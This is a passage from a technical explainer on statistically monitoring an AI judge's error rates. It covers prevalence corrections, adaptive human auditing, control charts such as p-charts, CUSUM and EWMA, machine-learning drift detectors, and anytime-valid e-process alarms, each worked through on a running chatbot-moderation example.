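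In production, Pinterest usually reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric should detect. In the example, *f* is more than half the measured rate, so the correction would apply. Leaving small errors uncorrected is more defensible for watching trends than for reporting the rate itself, because a constant excess mostly cancels in week-to-week comparisons.

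### How much a real judge saves

Chen and colleagues tested the estimators on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. They took three pairs of models, each with 414 to 494 human votes, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each of 1,000 random splits, each estimator used a tenth of the human votes to estimate the win rate with a 90% interval. Treating the judge's verdicts as true failed badly, and for some combinations of judge and pair the interval never contained the correct win rate. The tuned methods had close to 90% coverage, with intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Plain prediction-powered inference needed intervals 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and Rogan–Gladen needed 0.76 to 0.96, which is nearly useless because a win rate can only lie between 0 and 1.

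By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the best corrected intervals. These judges agreed only weakly with people. *K* is about 0.22 for the best combination, GPT-5.2 judging Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 0.02 for the worst, so the correction could save little, and estimating it used up some of that saving.

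*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* reached a similar result on exam questions. It had eight models judge one another's answers and compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate each judge with the number needed to audit the answers directly, at equal precision. Calibration needed fewer labels in 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which adds images. The comparison favoured the judges, because it assumed unlimited free verdicts and ignored the effort of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to calibrate on. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 answers about 80% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved everything would be right almost as often as Sonnet. However, the study used a Rogan–Gladen-type correction. A tuned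 estimator would have done better, because in large samples it is never worse than the human labels alone.

An operator may want to decide whether a system's failure rate is below a tolerance α, rather than estimate the rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by converting α into the share of answers the judge would flag if the failure rate were exactly α. Suppose the operator wants to show that violations make up less than 4% of all a chatbot's answers, and the estimates of *r* and *f* from 300 random labels happen to equal the judge's true rates. For a chatbot exactly at the tolerance, the judge would flag 0.863 × 4% + 0.0207 × 96%, or 5.4%, of answers. It flags 5.0% of this chatbot's answers, which is below that threshold. But the 300 labels include only about ten violations, so the estimates are uncertain, and the test lowers the threshold to allow for that.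 At a 5% risk of wrongly certifying, the threshold drops to 3.9% and the chatbot fails, although its true violation rate is 3.5%.

Feng and colleagues also derive when such a test has more power than one on the human labels alone. With large samples, it does if

(r − f)² > [α² r(1 − r)/θ + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/(1 − θ)] ÷ [θ(1 − θ)]

For this operator the left side is 0.71 and the right side is 0.74, so it should leave the judge out of the test. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies, the judge-assisted test beat human labels alone when the judge was good, but tests built on prediction-powered inference usually did better than both. Feng and colleagues prefer their version because it shows which of the judge's errors is causing the problem. They say it controls false certification in finite samples, but their theorem allows an extra error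 that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes, including the number of labelled failures. They warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, as they usually are in safety monitoring.

### Choosing which items to label

Everything so far fixes the labelling rates in advance. An adaptive method decides item by item, as the verdicts come in. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* predicts each item's human label from the judges' outputs and sets a probability π of asking a person. A random draw then decides. If nobody audits the item, it contributes its predicted label. If somebody does, it contributes

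prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ π

If an item has a one-in-five chance of being audited, its correction counts five times when the audit happens, so on average the corrections cancel the prediction errors exactly. The guarantee therefore holds even for badly degraded judges, as long as every audit probability is known and above zero. The method turns the predictions and weighted corrections into an e-process, a running measure of evidence that people may inspect at any time. The resulting interval is valid whenever the operator chooses to stop. The method assumes that the population doesn't change and that the human labels contain no errors.

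On a set of news headlines, 55% of them misinformation, the method needed an average of 616 human labels to reach a 95% interval 0.10 wide, 17% fewer than the 742 needed by the strongest competing method. The test created its data streams by resampling a finished dataset, and misinformation was far from rare in it. Being able to stop at any time also requires more labels. An operator that fixed its sample size in advance and looked at the results only once would get an equally narrow interval from about 380 human labels, without using a judge.

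Choosing which items to audit accounts for only part of the reduction in labels. In a synthetic test that kept the rest of the method fixed, the learned audit rule needed 10.4% fewer labels than giving every item the same chance of being audited. Auditing where the judges were unsure did about as well as this uniform rate, and auditing where they disagreed did much worse. Neither uncertainty nor disagreement among the judges reliably predicts where the *human* label is hard to predict.

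Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, are more sceptical of adaptive sampling. They re-examined Zrnic and Candès's 2024 scheme, which mixes a constant labelling rate with one that rises with the model's estimated uncertainty. On an opinion survey, using only the constant rate gave slightly narrower intervals than the original equal mixture. Their own rule, which soon settles at a constant rate, matched the uncertainty-driven scheme on that survey, two other real datasets and a synthetic one.

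The theory covers only sampling rules that may use past items but not the current one, and among those it favours a constant rate at the limit of the budget. Uncertainty about the current item didn't help either, but that is an experimental finding on four datasets, not a proof that uncertainty-driven sampling is asymptotically no better than a fixed rate.

The two sets of results are consistent, because the gain from adaptive sampling depends on how much items differ. When the probability limits don't bind, the gain from the ideal adaptive rule is the variance, across items, of the human label's standard deviation, divided by the audit rate. If every label is about equally hard to predict, that variance is near zero and a constant rate works about as well as any other. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.49 for flagged answers and 0.07 for passed ones, and shifting labels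 towards the flagged pile halves the variance of the estimate. An operator looking for rare violations therefore gains more from adaptive sampling than one estimating an approval rating near 50%. A fixed division of labels between the two piles achieves most of that gain and is much simpler to run than a rule that keeps updating.

### Corrections carried over from an older sample

Human labels are expensive, so operators will be tempted to estimate a correction once and reuse it for months. Whether this works depends on the correction method and on what has changed since the estimate. The table shows the results of applying corrections that were exact in the original week to the judge's new verdicts.

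| Change since the labelled sample | True share | Rogan–Gladen, old *r* and *f* | Prediction-powered, old gap | Double sampling, old shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations double, judge unchanged | 7.0% | 7.0% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| False-positive rate rises from 2.07% to 3% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Sensitivity falls from 86% to 70% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.1% |

Rogan–Gladen is the least precise method on fresh labels, but it is the only one that still works when the share of violations changes. It uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which describe how the judge treats each kind of answer and can stay the same when the mix of answers changes. The other two methods store quantities that depend on that mix. For example, when violations become more common, a larger share of flagged answers are real violations, so the old share of 60% is too low.

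This advantage disappears if the judge changes, or if the new violations are harder to spot than the old ones. In the last row, the judge has become worse at catching violations, and all three stale corrections show an improvement in the chatbot. The intervals don't reveal the problem, because there are as many old labels as before and the judge's share of flags is calculated from 50,000 verdicts. A fresh random sample from the current week would make all three methods approximately right again in all three rows, leaving the operator little reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen.

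When violations are rare, a very small change in a model's error rate is enough to distort the corrected estimate. In Pinterest's example, suppose the model's false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, one more false flag in every 2,000 harmless views. A correction that still uses the old rate would put prevalence at 0.16% instead of the true 0.1%. Dobi and colleagues therefore require a validation set from the same period as the estimate. They draw it with the same sampling probabilities as the main sample, because a set assembled for convenience can misstate the error rates on the content users see most.

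## Control charts for the error rate of a check

An acceptance plan can combine several weeks of reviews only by treating them as one batch, which hides when a problem began. A control chart keeps the weeks in order, so the operator can compare each new result with the judge's past record and investigate when the difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

### Baseline and monitoring

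*Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, a textbook chapter, divides control charting into two periods. In *Phase I*, the baseline period, operators calculate trial limits from past results and investigate any point outside them. If they find a cause they can prevent in future, they remove that point and recalculate the limits. They repeat this until the process looks stable at an acceptable level. In *Phase II*, the monitoring period, they keep the limits fixed and check each new point against them.

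The chapter's example is a factory that makes cardboard cans for orange juice. Inspectors took 30 samples of 50 cans at half-hour intervals, and two samples had too many defective cans. When the staff sorted the defects by type, more than 65% were sealing and adhesive failures, which usually come from operator error. An inexperienced temporary worker had been running the machine during one of the two half-hours, and the other came after a new batch of cardboard. With those two samples removed, the factory considered the process stable, but 21.5% of the cans were defective. Engineers then adjusted the machine and the rate settled at about 11%, still unacceptable. By then every point was inside the limits, so the chart didn't show what to fix next.

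For pass-or-fail results like these, the usual chart is the *p-chart*, which plots the share of failures in each sample. Its centre line is the baseline share p̄, and for samples of *n* items its limits are

p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

The square root is the standard deviation of a sample share when items fail independently at the rate p̄. Statisticians write the standard deviation as σ (sigma), so these are called *three-sigma limits*.

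The chapter recommends at least 25 baseline samples, which for this operator means 7,500 reviews of passed answers over almost six months. If those reviews give a false-pass rate of 0.5%, the limits for a weekly sample of 300 are 0.5% ± 1.22 percentage points. The upper limit is 1.72%, or 5.2 false passes, so the chart signals at six. The lower limit is negative, so no week can fall below it, however good the judge becomes. The operator would need about 1,800 reviews per sample for a lower limit above zero.

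This calculation doesn't use the operator's 1% tolerance. The chapter advises against drawing such a requirement on the chart, whose limits describe how the process has behaved rather than what users need. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the tolerance into the test for predictive medical models, by testing whether performance has fallen by more than a stated margin since deployment. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for surveillance after deployment.

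### Choosing the subgroup

Each point on the chart summarises a *subgroup*, a set of items that the operator reviews together. The chapter recommends *rational subgroups*. The items in each one come from a period short enough that they differ only by ordinary variation, and the subgroups are far enough apart in time for something to change between them. If the operator installs a new judge prompt midweek, a weekly subgroup mixes answers from the old and new prompts and dilutes any difference between them. The operator should start a new subgroup on the day of a known change.

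The p-chart works poorly with small subgroups when failures are rare. If reviewers read 43 answers a day instead of 300 a week, the number of reviews stays the same, but the chart has to signal at two or three false passes. If it signals at two, it gives a false alarm every 51 days on average when the judge is stable. If it signals at three, false alarms are very rare, but the chart takes 37 days on average to detect a tripling of the false-pass rate, compared with 24 days for the weekly chart. The weekly chart is faster because it adds up seven days of false passes before comparing the total with a limit.

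### Average run length

The *average run length* is the expected number of samples until a chart signals. It should be long while the judge is stable and short after the judge changes. On a p-chart with independent samples, each sample has the same probability *s* of falling outside the limits, so the average run length is 1/*s*.

For a normally distributed statistic, three-sigma limits give a false alarm every 370 samples on average, but the normal approximation is poor for small counts. With the true rate at 0.5%, the exact binomial probability of six or more false passes in 300 is 0.43%, which gives an average run length of 231 weeks. If the operator reviewed only 250 answers a week, the same formula would put the limit at 4.6, so five false passes would trigger an alarm and the average run length would drop to 112 weeks. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a later chapter of the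 same textbook, gives a worse case. For counts with a mean of 1.88, the upper limit is 5.99, so a count of six triggers an alarm, and false alarms come every 79 samples on average. An operator with small counts should choose the limit from the exact distribution.

Run lengths also vary widely around their average. An average of 231 weeks between false alarms still leaves about a 20% chance of one in the first year. There is a 10% chance of at least one false alarm in the 25 baseline weeks, so the operator shouldn't assume that every unusual baseline week has a cause.

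### Disagreement compared with false passes

Suppose the judge gets worse at catching violations and its false-pass rate triples to 1.5%. It still passes 47,500 answers a week, but about 712 of them are violations instead of 238. False flags stay at 1,000. The operator could chart all disagreements in a random sample of 300 answers, or false passes in a random sample of 300 passed answers.

| | All disagreements, 300 random answers | False passes, 300 passed answers |
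|---|---|---|
| Expected count before | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Expected count after | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation before | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Count that signals | 16 | 6 |
| Weekly probability of a signal after the change | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| Average weeks to a signal after the change | 18 | 3.4 |
| Average weeks between false alarms | 269 | 231 |

The expected count rises by about three in both columns, and false alarms are about equally rare. The disagreement chart is noisier because its random sample of 300 answers contains about six false flags on average, whose number varies from week to week regardless of the change. The rise of three is therefore only about one standard deviation on that chart, compared with about two and a half on the chart of passed answers.

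The tripling lets about 475 extra violations through every week. On average, about 8,500 extra violations reach users before the disagreement chart signals, compared with about 1,600 before the other chart does. In one run in ten, the disagreement chart takes more than 40 weeks to signal.

The disagreement chart can also miss the change completely if the judge has become more lenient overall, because fewer false flags can offset the additional false passes.

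### The Western Electric rules

A p-chart with only three-sigma limits makes no use of earlier points. Five false passes in each of three successive weeks would be very unusual for this judge, but none of the three points would signal. Engineers at Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell system, published extra rules in a 1956 handbook to catch patterns of this kind. Their main rules signal when

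- one point falls outside the three-sigma limits,
- two out of three consecutive points fall more than two sigma from the centre line, on the same side,
- four out of five fall more than one sigma from it, on the same side, or
- eight consecutive points fall on the same side of it.

Each rule adds chances for a false alarm. For a normally distributed statistic, using all four reduces the average number of samples between false alarms from 370 to about 92.

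The same trade-off appears if the operator adds only the two-out-of-three rule to its chart of passed answers, and applies it only to increases. Two sigma above the centre line is 3.9 false passes, so the chart now also signals when two out of three consecutive weeks have at least four. On average, it detects the tripled rate in 2.4 weeks instead of 3.4 and a doubling to 1% in 6 weeks instead of 12, but it gives a false alarm every 93 weeks instead of every 231.

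The rules also assume that points are equally likely to fall on either side of the centre line. With an average of 1.5 false passes a week, a stable judge's count falls below the line in 56% of weeks. Runs of eight points below the line occur about five times as often as runs above it, so an operator using the eight-point rule would mistake these runs for improvement.

### CUSUM

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published a better way of adding up small deviations in 1954. His *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total *C*. For detecting increases, it starts at zero and changes with each new result *x* according to

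C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + x_t − k)

The *reference value* k lies between the level expected when the process is stable and the level the operator wants to detect. Results above k increase the total C, and results below k reduce it. The total can't fall below zero, so good results don't accumulate over a long period and hide a later deterioration. The chart signals when C exceeds a *threshold* h, which the operator chooses to give an acceptable average time between false alarms. A second total with the signs reversed can detect decreases.

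If x is in standard deviations from its normal mean, the usual choice for k is half the shift that the operator wants to detect. For counts, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives

k = (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ ln(μ₁/μ₀)

where μ₀ is the acceptable mean count and μ₁ the unacceptable one. For a rise from 1.5 to 4.5 false passes a week, k is 2.73.

The chapter applies this to a Motorola factory that pulled on the fine gold wires in its sensors until they broke, and counted one kind of break in each sample of 16. The acceptable mean was 1.88 breaks per sample and the unacceptable mean was 3.2. The CUSUM signalled at the tenth sample and the ordinary count chart at the fourteenth. The calculated advantage is smaller, with the CUSUM taking an average of 8.8 samples to detect the change and the count chart 9.5. The CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms, averaging one every 109 samples compared with one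 every 79. Rounding k from 2.48 down to 2, close to the acceptable mean, may have reduced the CUSUM's advantage. In another example from the chapter, where the mean count rises from 4 to 6, the CUSUM needs an average of 9.7 samples to detect the change and the ordinary chart needs 23.5.

The operator doesn't have to wait for a full week of reviews. *A general approach to modeling CUSUM charts for a proportion* (2000) compares a CUSUM that adds a point after each sample of *n* items with a *Bernoulli CUSUM* that updates after every item. The Bernoulli version adds the logarithm of how much more likely the latest result is at the bad rate p₁ than at the stable rate p₀:

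- after a false pass, add ln(p₁/p₀)
- after an acceptable answer, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative

With p₀ at 0.5% and p₁ at 1.5%, a false pass adds 1.0986 to the total and an acceptable answer subtracts 0.0101, so one false pass cancels about 109 acceptable answers. The total tends to rise when the false-pass rate is above 0.91% and fall when it is lower. Over 300 answers, 0.91% is 2.73 false passes, which is the value of k for weekly counts. With a threshold of 5.45, a chart starting from zero signals after six false passes within about 120 answers, or seven within about 230.

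The CUSUM tracks the logarithm of the ratio in Wald's sequential test, but it starts again whenever the evidence favours the stable rate. Wald's test instead accepts the batch when the ratio becomes low enough.

The table gives the average number of weeks to a signal for four charts of passed answers. The CUSUM figures are approximate and assume that reviewers read 300 answers spread evenly over each week. The threshold would be 5.45 for the chart tuned to 1.5% and 4.53 for the one tuned to 1%.

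| True false-pass rate | p-chart | p-chart with two-out-of-three rule | CUSUM tuned to 1% | CUSUM tuned to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (false alarm) | 231 | 93 | 234 | 234 |
| 1% | 12.1 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| 1.5% | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Each CUSUM detects a change almost as fast as the p-chart with the extra rule, with less than half as many false alarms. The choice of p₁ makes little difference here. An operator with a 1% tolerance would probably choose the chart tuned to 1%, because a doubling of the error rate is the harder change to detect and already brings the judge to that tolerance.

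Even so, six and a half weeks is a long time to detect a doubling of the error rate. At 300 reviews a week, a doubling adds only about 13 false passes over two months, which limits how quickly any chart can detect it.

### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay in detecting a change among all rules with at least a given average time between false alarms. The worst case is taken over both when the change happens and the results before it. CUSUM's average delay is longest when the change happens while its total is at zero.

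The proof assumes that the results are independent, that the user knows their exact distribution before and after the change, and that the change is sudden and permanent. For this operator, the false-pass rate would have to be exactly 0.5% until some moment and exactly p₁ from then on. If it rises to a different level, or rises gradually over several months, another rule may detect the change faster.

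Lecture notes often state the result more broadly than the theorem allows. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, writes that among all charts with the same average time between false alarms, the chart with the right k has the shortest average run length for the shift it targets. But starting the total at h/2 instead of zero can give a faster chart. In *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this change cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 samples to 6.35, while the time between false alarms drops only from 465 to 430. A slightly higher threshold would restore the 465 and keep almost all of the gain. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the modified chart is faster only if the shift is already there at the start.

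That *head start* suits an operator that has just corrected a judge's prompt and wants to know quickly whether the correction failed. The chapter recommends it only after such a restart, since using it all the time can increase false alarms.

### EWMA

The *exponentially weighted moving average* chart, or EWMA, plots an average in which older results count for less:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_(t−1)

It starts at the baseline mean μ. The latest result has weight λ, the one before it λ(1 − λ), and so on. With λ at 0.2, the last three weeks together have about half the weight. If σ is the standard deviation of a single result, the limits are

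μ ± Lσ × √(λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)])

where the bracket approaches 1 as t grows. A larger L makes false alarms rarer. The limits are narrower at first because z has had little time to vary.

With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the chapter's values for normal data, this operator's long-run upper limit is 2.7 false passes. A week with six false passes would raise z from its usual 1.5 to 2.4, so the EWMA chart would not signal, although the p-chart would. Two consecutive weeks with five false passes each would raise z from 1.5 to 2.2 and then to 2.76, which signals on the EWMA chart but not on the p-chart.

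*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares average run lengths for single, normally distributed measurements. The Shewhart chart has three-sigma limits and no extra rules, and the CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | EWMA, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
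| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 4.01 | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 2.36 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.39 |

JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from a maker of statistics software, has a finer table. In it, CUSUM detects shifts below about 2.5 standard deviations faster than the Shewhart chart and larger shifts more slowly. For a shift of half a standard deviation, CUSUM is about four times as fast. The EWMA with λ at 0.4 is the fairest comparison with the Shewhart chart, because both have a false alarm every 370 samples on average. That EWMA is faster for every shift in the table up to three standard deviations and slightly slower at four.

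The tripled false-pass rate is a shift of about 2.5 standard deviations on the weekly chart of passed answers, so a more elaborate chart can't detect it much sooner. A doubled rate is a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations, and CUSUM and EWMA charts help much more with shifts of that size. According to the chapter, practitioners often run a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart together to catch both small and large shifts. An operator that updates a Bernoulli CUSUM after every review has less need for the Shewhart chart. If the false-pass rate jumped to 5%, that CUSUM would signal after about 130 reviews on average, before the next weekly point on the p-chart.

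### Charts of the gap between failures

For much rarer failures, the weekly count is usually zero. If the judge's false-pass rate were 0.05%, 86% of weekly samples would contain no false passes, and the p-chart would signal whenever a week had two or more. Reviewers can instead plot a point for each false pass, showing how many answers they had read since the previous false pass. At a constant rate *p*, this gap has a geometric distribution with a mean of 1/p, and the probability of a gap of at most *g* answers is 1 − (1 − p)^g.

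Three-sigma limits don't work for these gaps. The gaps' standard deviation is about as large as their mean, so the lower limit is negative and can never signal that failures are coming too close together. In 1994, Lloyd Nelson proposed transforming the gaps to make them roughly normal before charting them.

A single gap is weak evidence because short gaps are common even when false passes are rare. At the original rate of 0.5%, the average gap is 200 answers. The strictest possible chart of single gaps signals only when two reviewed answers in a row are false passes. It gives a false alarm about every 134 weeks and takes about 15 weeks to detect a tripled rate, so it gives false alarms more often than the p-chart and detects the increase more slowly.

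A useful chart therefore has to combine several gaps. The *sets method*, which epidemiologists have used for rare diseases, signals after several short gaps in a row. It records only whether each gap was short, whereas the Bernoulli CUSUM uses the length of every gap, because each acceptable answer lowers its total a little. *Applications of Control Charts in Medicine and Epidemiology* compares the sets method and its variants with the Bernoulli CUSUM for rare health events, and finds the CUSUM better in all but a very few cases. It also finds that many earlier comparisons relied on unrealistic or unstated assumptions.

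At a rate of 0.05%, the operator finds a false pass about once every seven weeks. Even if the rate triples, it would wait more than two weeks for each one. To get a faster warning, the operator has to review more answers or track a more frequent event that tends to accompany false passes.

### Drift detectors from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers developed similar detectors for models that make a stream of predictions and later receive the correct answers. Xie puts control charts and these detectors in a common form. The analyst reduces each interaction to a score, calculates a statistic from the scores so far, and raises an alarm when the statistic first passes a threshold chosen to control false alarms. For a language model, the score could be a human correction or the error rate for one group of users.

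The *Page–Hinkley test* is a one-sided CUSUM that needs no baseline period. It replaces k with the average of all results so far plus a small allowance δ, and signals when the running sum has risen more than a set amount above its lowest point. Measuring from the lowest point has the same effect as resetting the sum at zero. The operator can start monitoring at once, but the test compares the judge only with its own earlier results. A judge that was already bad on the first day therefore sets a bad baseline, and slow deterioration raises the average, which delays the alarm.

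João Gama and colleagues introduced the *Drift Detection Method*, or DDM, in 2004. After *t* items, it calculates the error rate p_t since the last reset and its standard deviation s_t = √(p_t(1 − p_t)/t). It also stores the values with the lowest sum so far as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p_t + s_t reaches p_min + 2s_min, and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min. This is close to a p-chart whose sample grows with every item and whose centre line is p_min.

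DDM detects drift more slowly the longer a process has been stable, because its sample keeps growing. Suppose false passes among this operator's reviewed answers arrived exactly at their expected rate. If that rate tripled after 25 stable weeks, DDM would declare drift about five weeks later. If it tripled after two stable years, DDM would take about nine weeks, because it would average the new false passes with 31,200 older reviews. A CUSUM avoids this slowdown because its total stays near zero however long the stable period lasts.

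In 2007, Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced *ADWIN* (adaptive windowing), which keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. When the averages of the two parts differ by more than a calculated bound, ADWIN discards the older part. The window therefore grows while the process is stable and shrinks after a change. ADWIN does not require a baseline rate or an assumption about the size of the change, and the bound limits how often it cuts the window by mistake.

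ADWIN's generality requires a lot of data. In its simplest form, with a false-alarm setting of 5%, the bound needs about 170,000 reviews on each side of the split to detect a rise from 0.5% to 1.5%. A sharper form that uses the observed variance needs far fewer, but ADWIN is still better suited to streams in which every item is labelled. An operator with 300 human reviews a week and a known baseline will usually do better with a Bernoulli CUSUM. The operator could still run ADWIN on the judge's 50,000 weekly verdicts to detect a change in the share of flagged answers.

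## Alarms that remain valid under continuous monitoring

An operator with a live dashboard will look at it every day, and perhaps after every review. But the false-alarm rate of a conventional 5% test applies only to a single look at a sample whose size the analyst chose in advance.

### Why repeated tests fail

Suppose the operator tests each week's 300 reviews separately at the 5% level, and the judge never changes. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) gives the general rule that if independent tests each have a false-alarm probability of 1/γ, the first false alarm takes γ tests on average and eventually occurs with probability 1.

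Pooling all the reviews so far before each test only slows the build-up of false alarms. A result based on 3,000 reviews depends mostly on the latest 2,700, so it is nearly a fresh test compared with the one after the first 300. The tests at 30,000 and 300,000 reviews are nearly fresh in the same way, and each adds another chance of a false alarm. For normally distributed data, a two-sided 5% test on accumulating data gives a false alarm about 19% of the time over ten equally spaced looks and 32% over fifty. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is certain. Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024), in *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, prove that a test of unbounded length cannot keep a constant significance requirement, although the requirement can come arbitrarily close to constant.

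Web companies ran into this problem in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a page on live users. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari and Pekelis (2015) called ordinary p-values "wholly unreliable" for users who monitor a test continuously and act on what they see. Adobe has since released an experimentation service whose intervals allow continuous monitoring, described in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023). *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 surveys with no real effect and checked the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Conventional p-values produced far too many false positives, while anytime-valid p-values kept the false positive rate below 5%.

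### Betting against "nothing has changed"

These methods treat monitoring as a series of bets. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis, which here is that the judge's false-pass rate is at most 0.5%. Before each review, the bettor fixes two multipliers, one for a false pass and one for an acceptable answer. Their average, weighted by the probabilities under the null, must be no more than 1. If *L* is the multiplier that the review result selects, the bettor's wealth *W* follows

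W_t = W_(t−1) × L_t, with W_0 = 1

This wealth is an *e-process*, which means that it never goes below zero and that, if the null is true, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, even one chosen by watching the results. Large wealth is evidence against the null, because a bettor is unlikely to get rich on bets that aren't favourable.

To look for a rise in the false-pass rate from 0.5% to 1.5%, the bettor can multiply wealth by the likelihood ratio after each result. A false pass multiplies wealth by 0.015 ÷ 0.005 = 3, and a correct pass multiplies it by 0.985 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.99. Under the null, the average multiplier is 0.005 × 3 + 0.995 × 0.98995, which is 1. Wald's sequential test uses the same kind of ratio.

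The reviews don't have to be independent as long as the next answer has at most a 0.5% chance of being a false pass, whatever has happened so far.

The bettor can change the multipliers at any time, for instance by estimating the new rate from earlier reviews, but must fix them before seeing the next result. A bettor who saw each result first could take the triple payout for every false pass and decline to bet on every acceptable answer. Wealth would then never fall, and it would reach 27 at the third false pass, which takes about 600 reviews on average even with a stable judge.

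*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, states that if the null is true, the probability that wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, if the bettor stops on first reaching 20, expected wealth is still at most 1, so the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check wealth after every review, raise an alarm at 20, and have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. For this bet the chance is about 3.5%, because wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

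The bound on false alarms can fail if the null rate is set below the true stable rate. If the stable rate were really 0.6%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm would be about 9%, so an operator with an uncertain baseline should set the null rate a little above the estimated rate.

### A quiet year

If the false-pass rate has just risen to 1.5% when monitoring starts, the logarithm of wealth grows by about 0.0065 per review on average. It has to reach 3.0, the logarithm of 20, which takes roughly 460 passed answers, or a week and a half. (Allowing for the overshoot, the average is about 520.)

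The same bet does very badly if the judge first performs well for a year. At a rate of 0.5%, the logarithm of wealth falls by about 0.0046 per review. After 15,600 reviews it is at −71, which leaves about 10⁻³¹ of a unit. If the rate then triples, the bettor has to recover that loss first, and wealth reaches 20 only after another 11,300 reviews, or 38 weeks. By then about 18,000 extra violations have reached users. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the monitor detects the change too late to be of much use.

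Every quarter, the operator could restart the bettor with one unit. A change halfway through a quarter would then take about six weeks to detect. Each restart also brings a new false-alarm risk of up to 5%, which adds up to a risk of up to about 19% over a year.

CUSUM handles long quiet periods better because its floor at zero on the logarithmic scale restores the bettor's wealth to one unit whenever it falls below that. Losses from a quiet year therefore don't delay a later alarm. But Ville's inequality doesn't apply when wealth is topped up this way. With an alarm at a wealth of 20, a stable judge would cause a false alarm about every 18 weeks. The CUSUM in the previous section therefore used a threshold of 5.45 on the logarithmic scale, where a wealth of 20 is only 3.0.

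Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, keep account of the new money. In one version, a new bettor joins before every review with one unit, and the monitor tracks their combined wealth:

M_t = L_t × (M_(t−1) + 1), with M_0 = 0

After *t* reviews the bettors have put in *t* units, so under the null their expected total is at most *t*. An *e-detector* is any nonnegative process whose expected value under the null, at any stopping time, is at most the expected number of observations by then. If the operator raises an alarm when an e-detector reaches *b*, the average run length is at least *b* observations.

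To guarantee an average of at least 234 weeks between false alarms, matching the earlier CUSUM's average, the operator would set *b* at 70,200 reviews. The e-detector would actually average over six years between false alarms and take about three weeks to detect a tripled rate, compared with two and a half weeks for the CUSUM. However, the CUSUM's 234-week average assumes that reviews are independent and that the stable rate is exactly 0.5%, while the e-detector's bound holds even if the rate varies below 0.5% and depends on the past.

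This is more useful when nobody knows the stable distribution. Shin and colleagues applied an e-detector to the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's point margins over eight seasons. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin was initially −1 or lower. They set the threshold to guarantee an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms. The detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

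### Ever a false alarm, or how often

Ville's inequality limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, while an average run length limits how often false alarms occur. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes the reciprocal of the average run length as the false alarm rate when the operator restarts the procedure after each false alarm.

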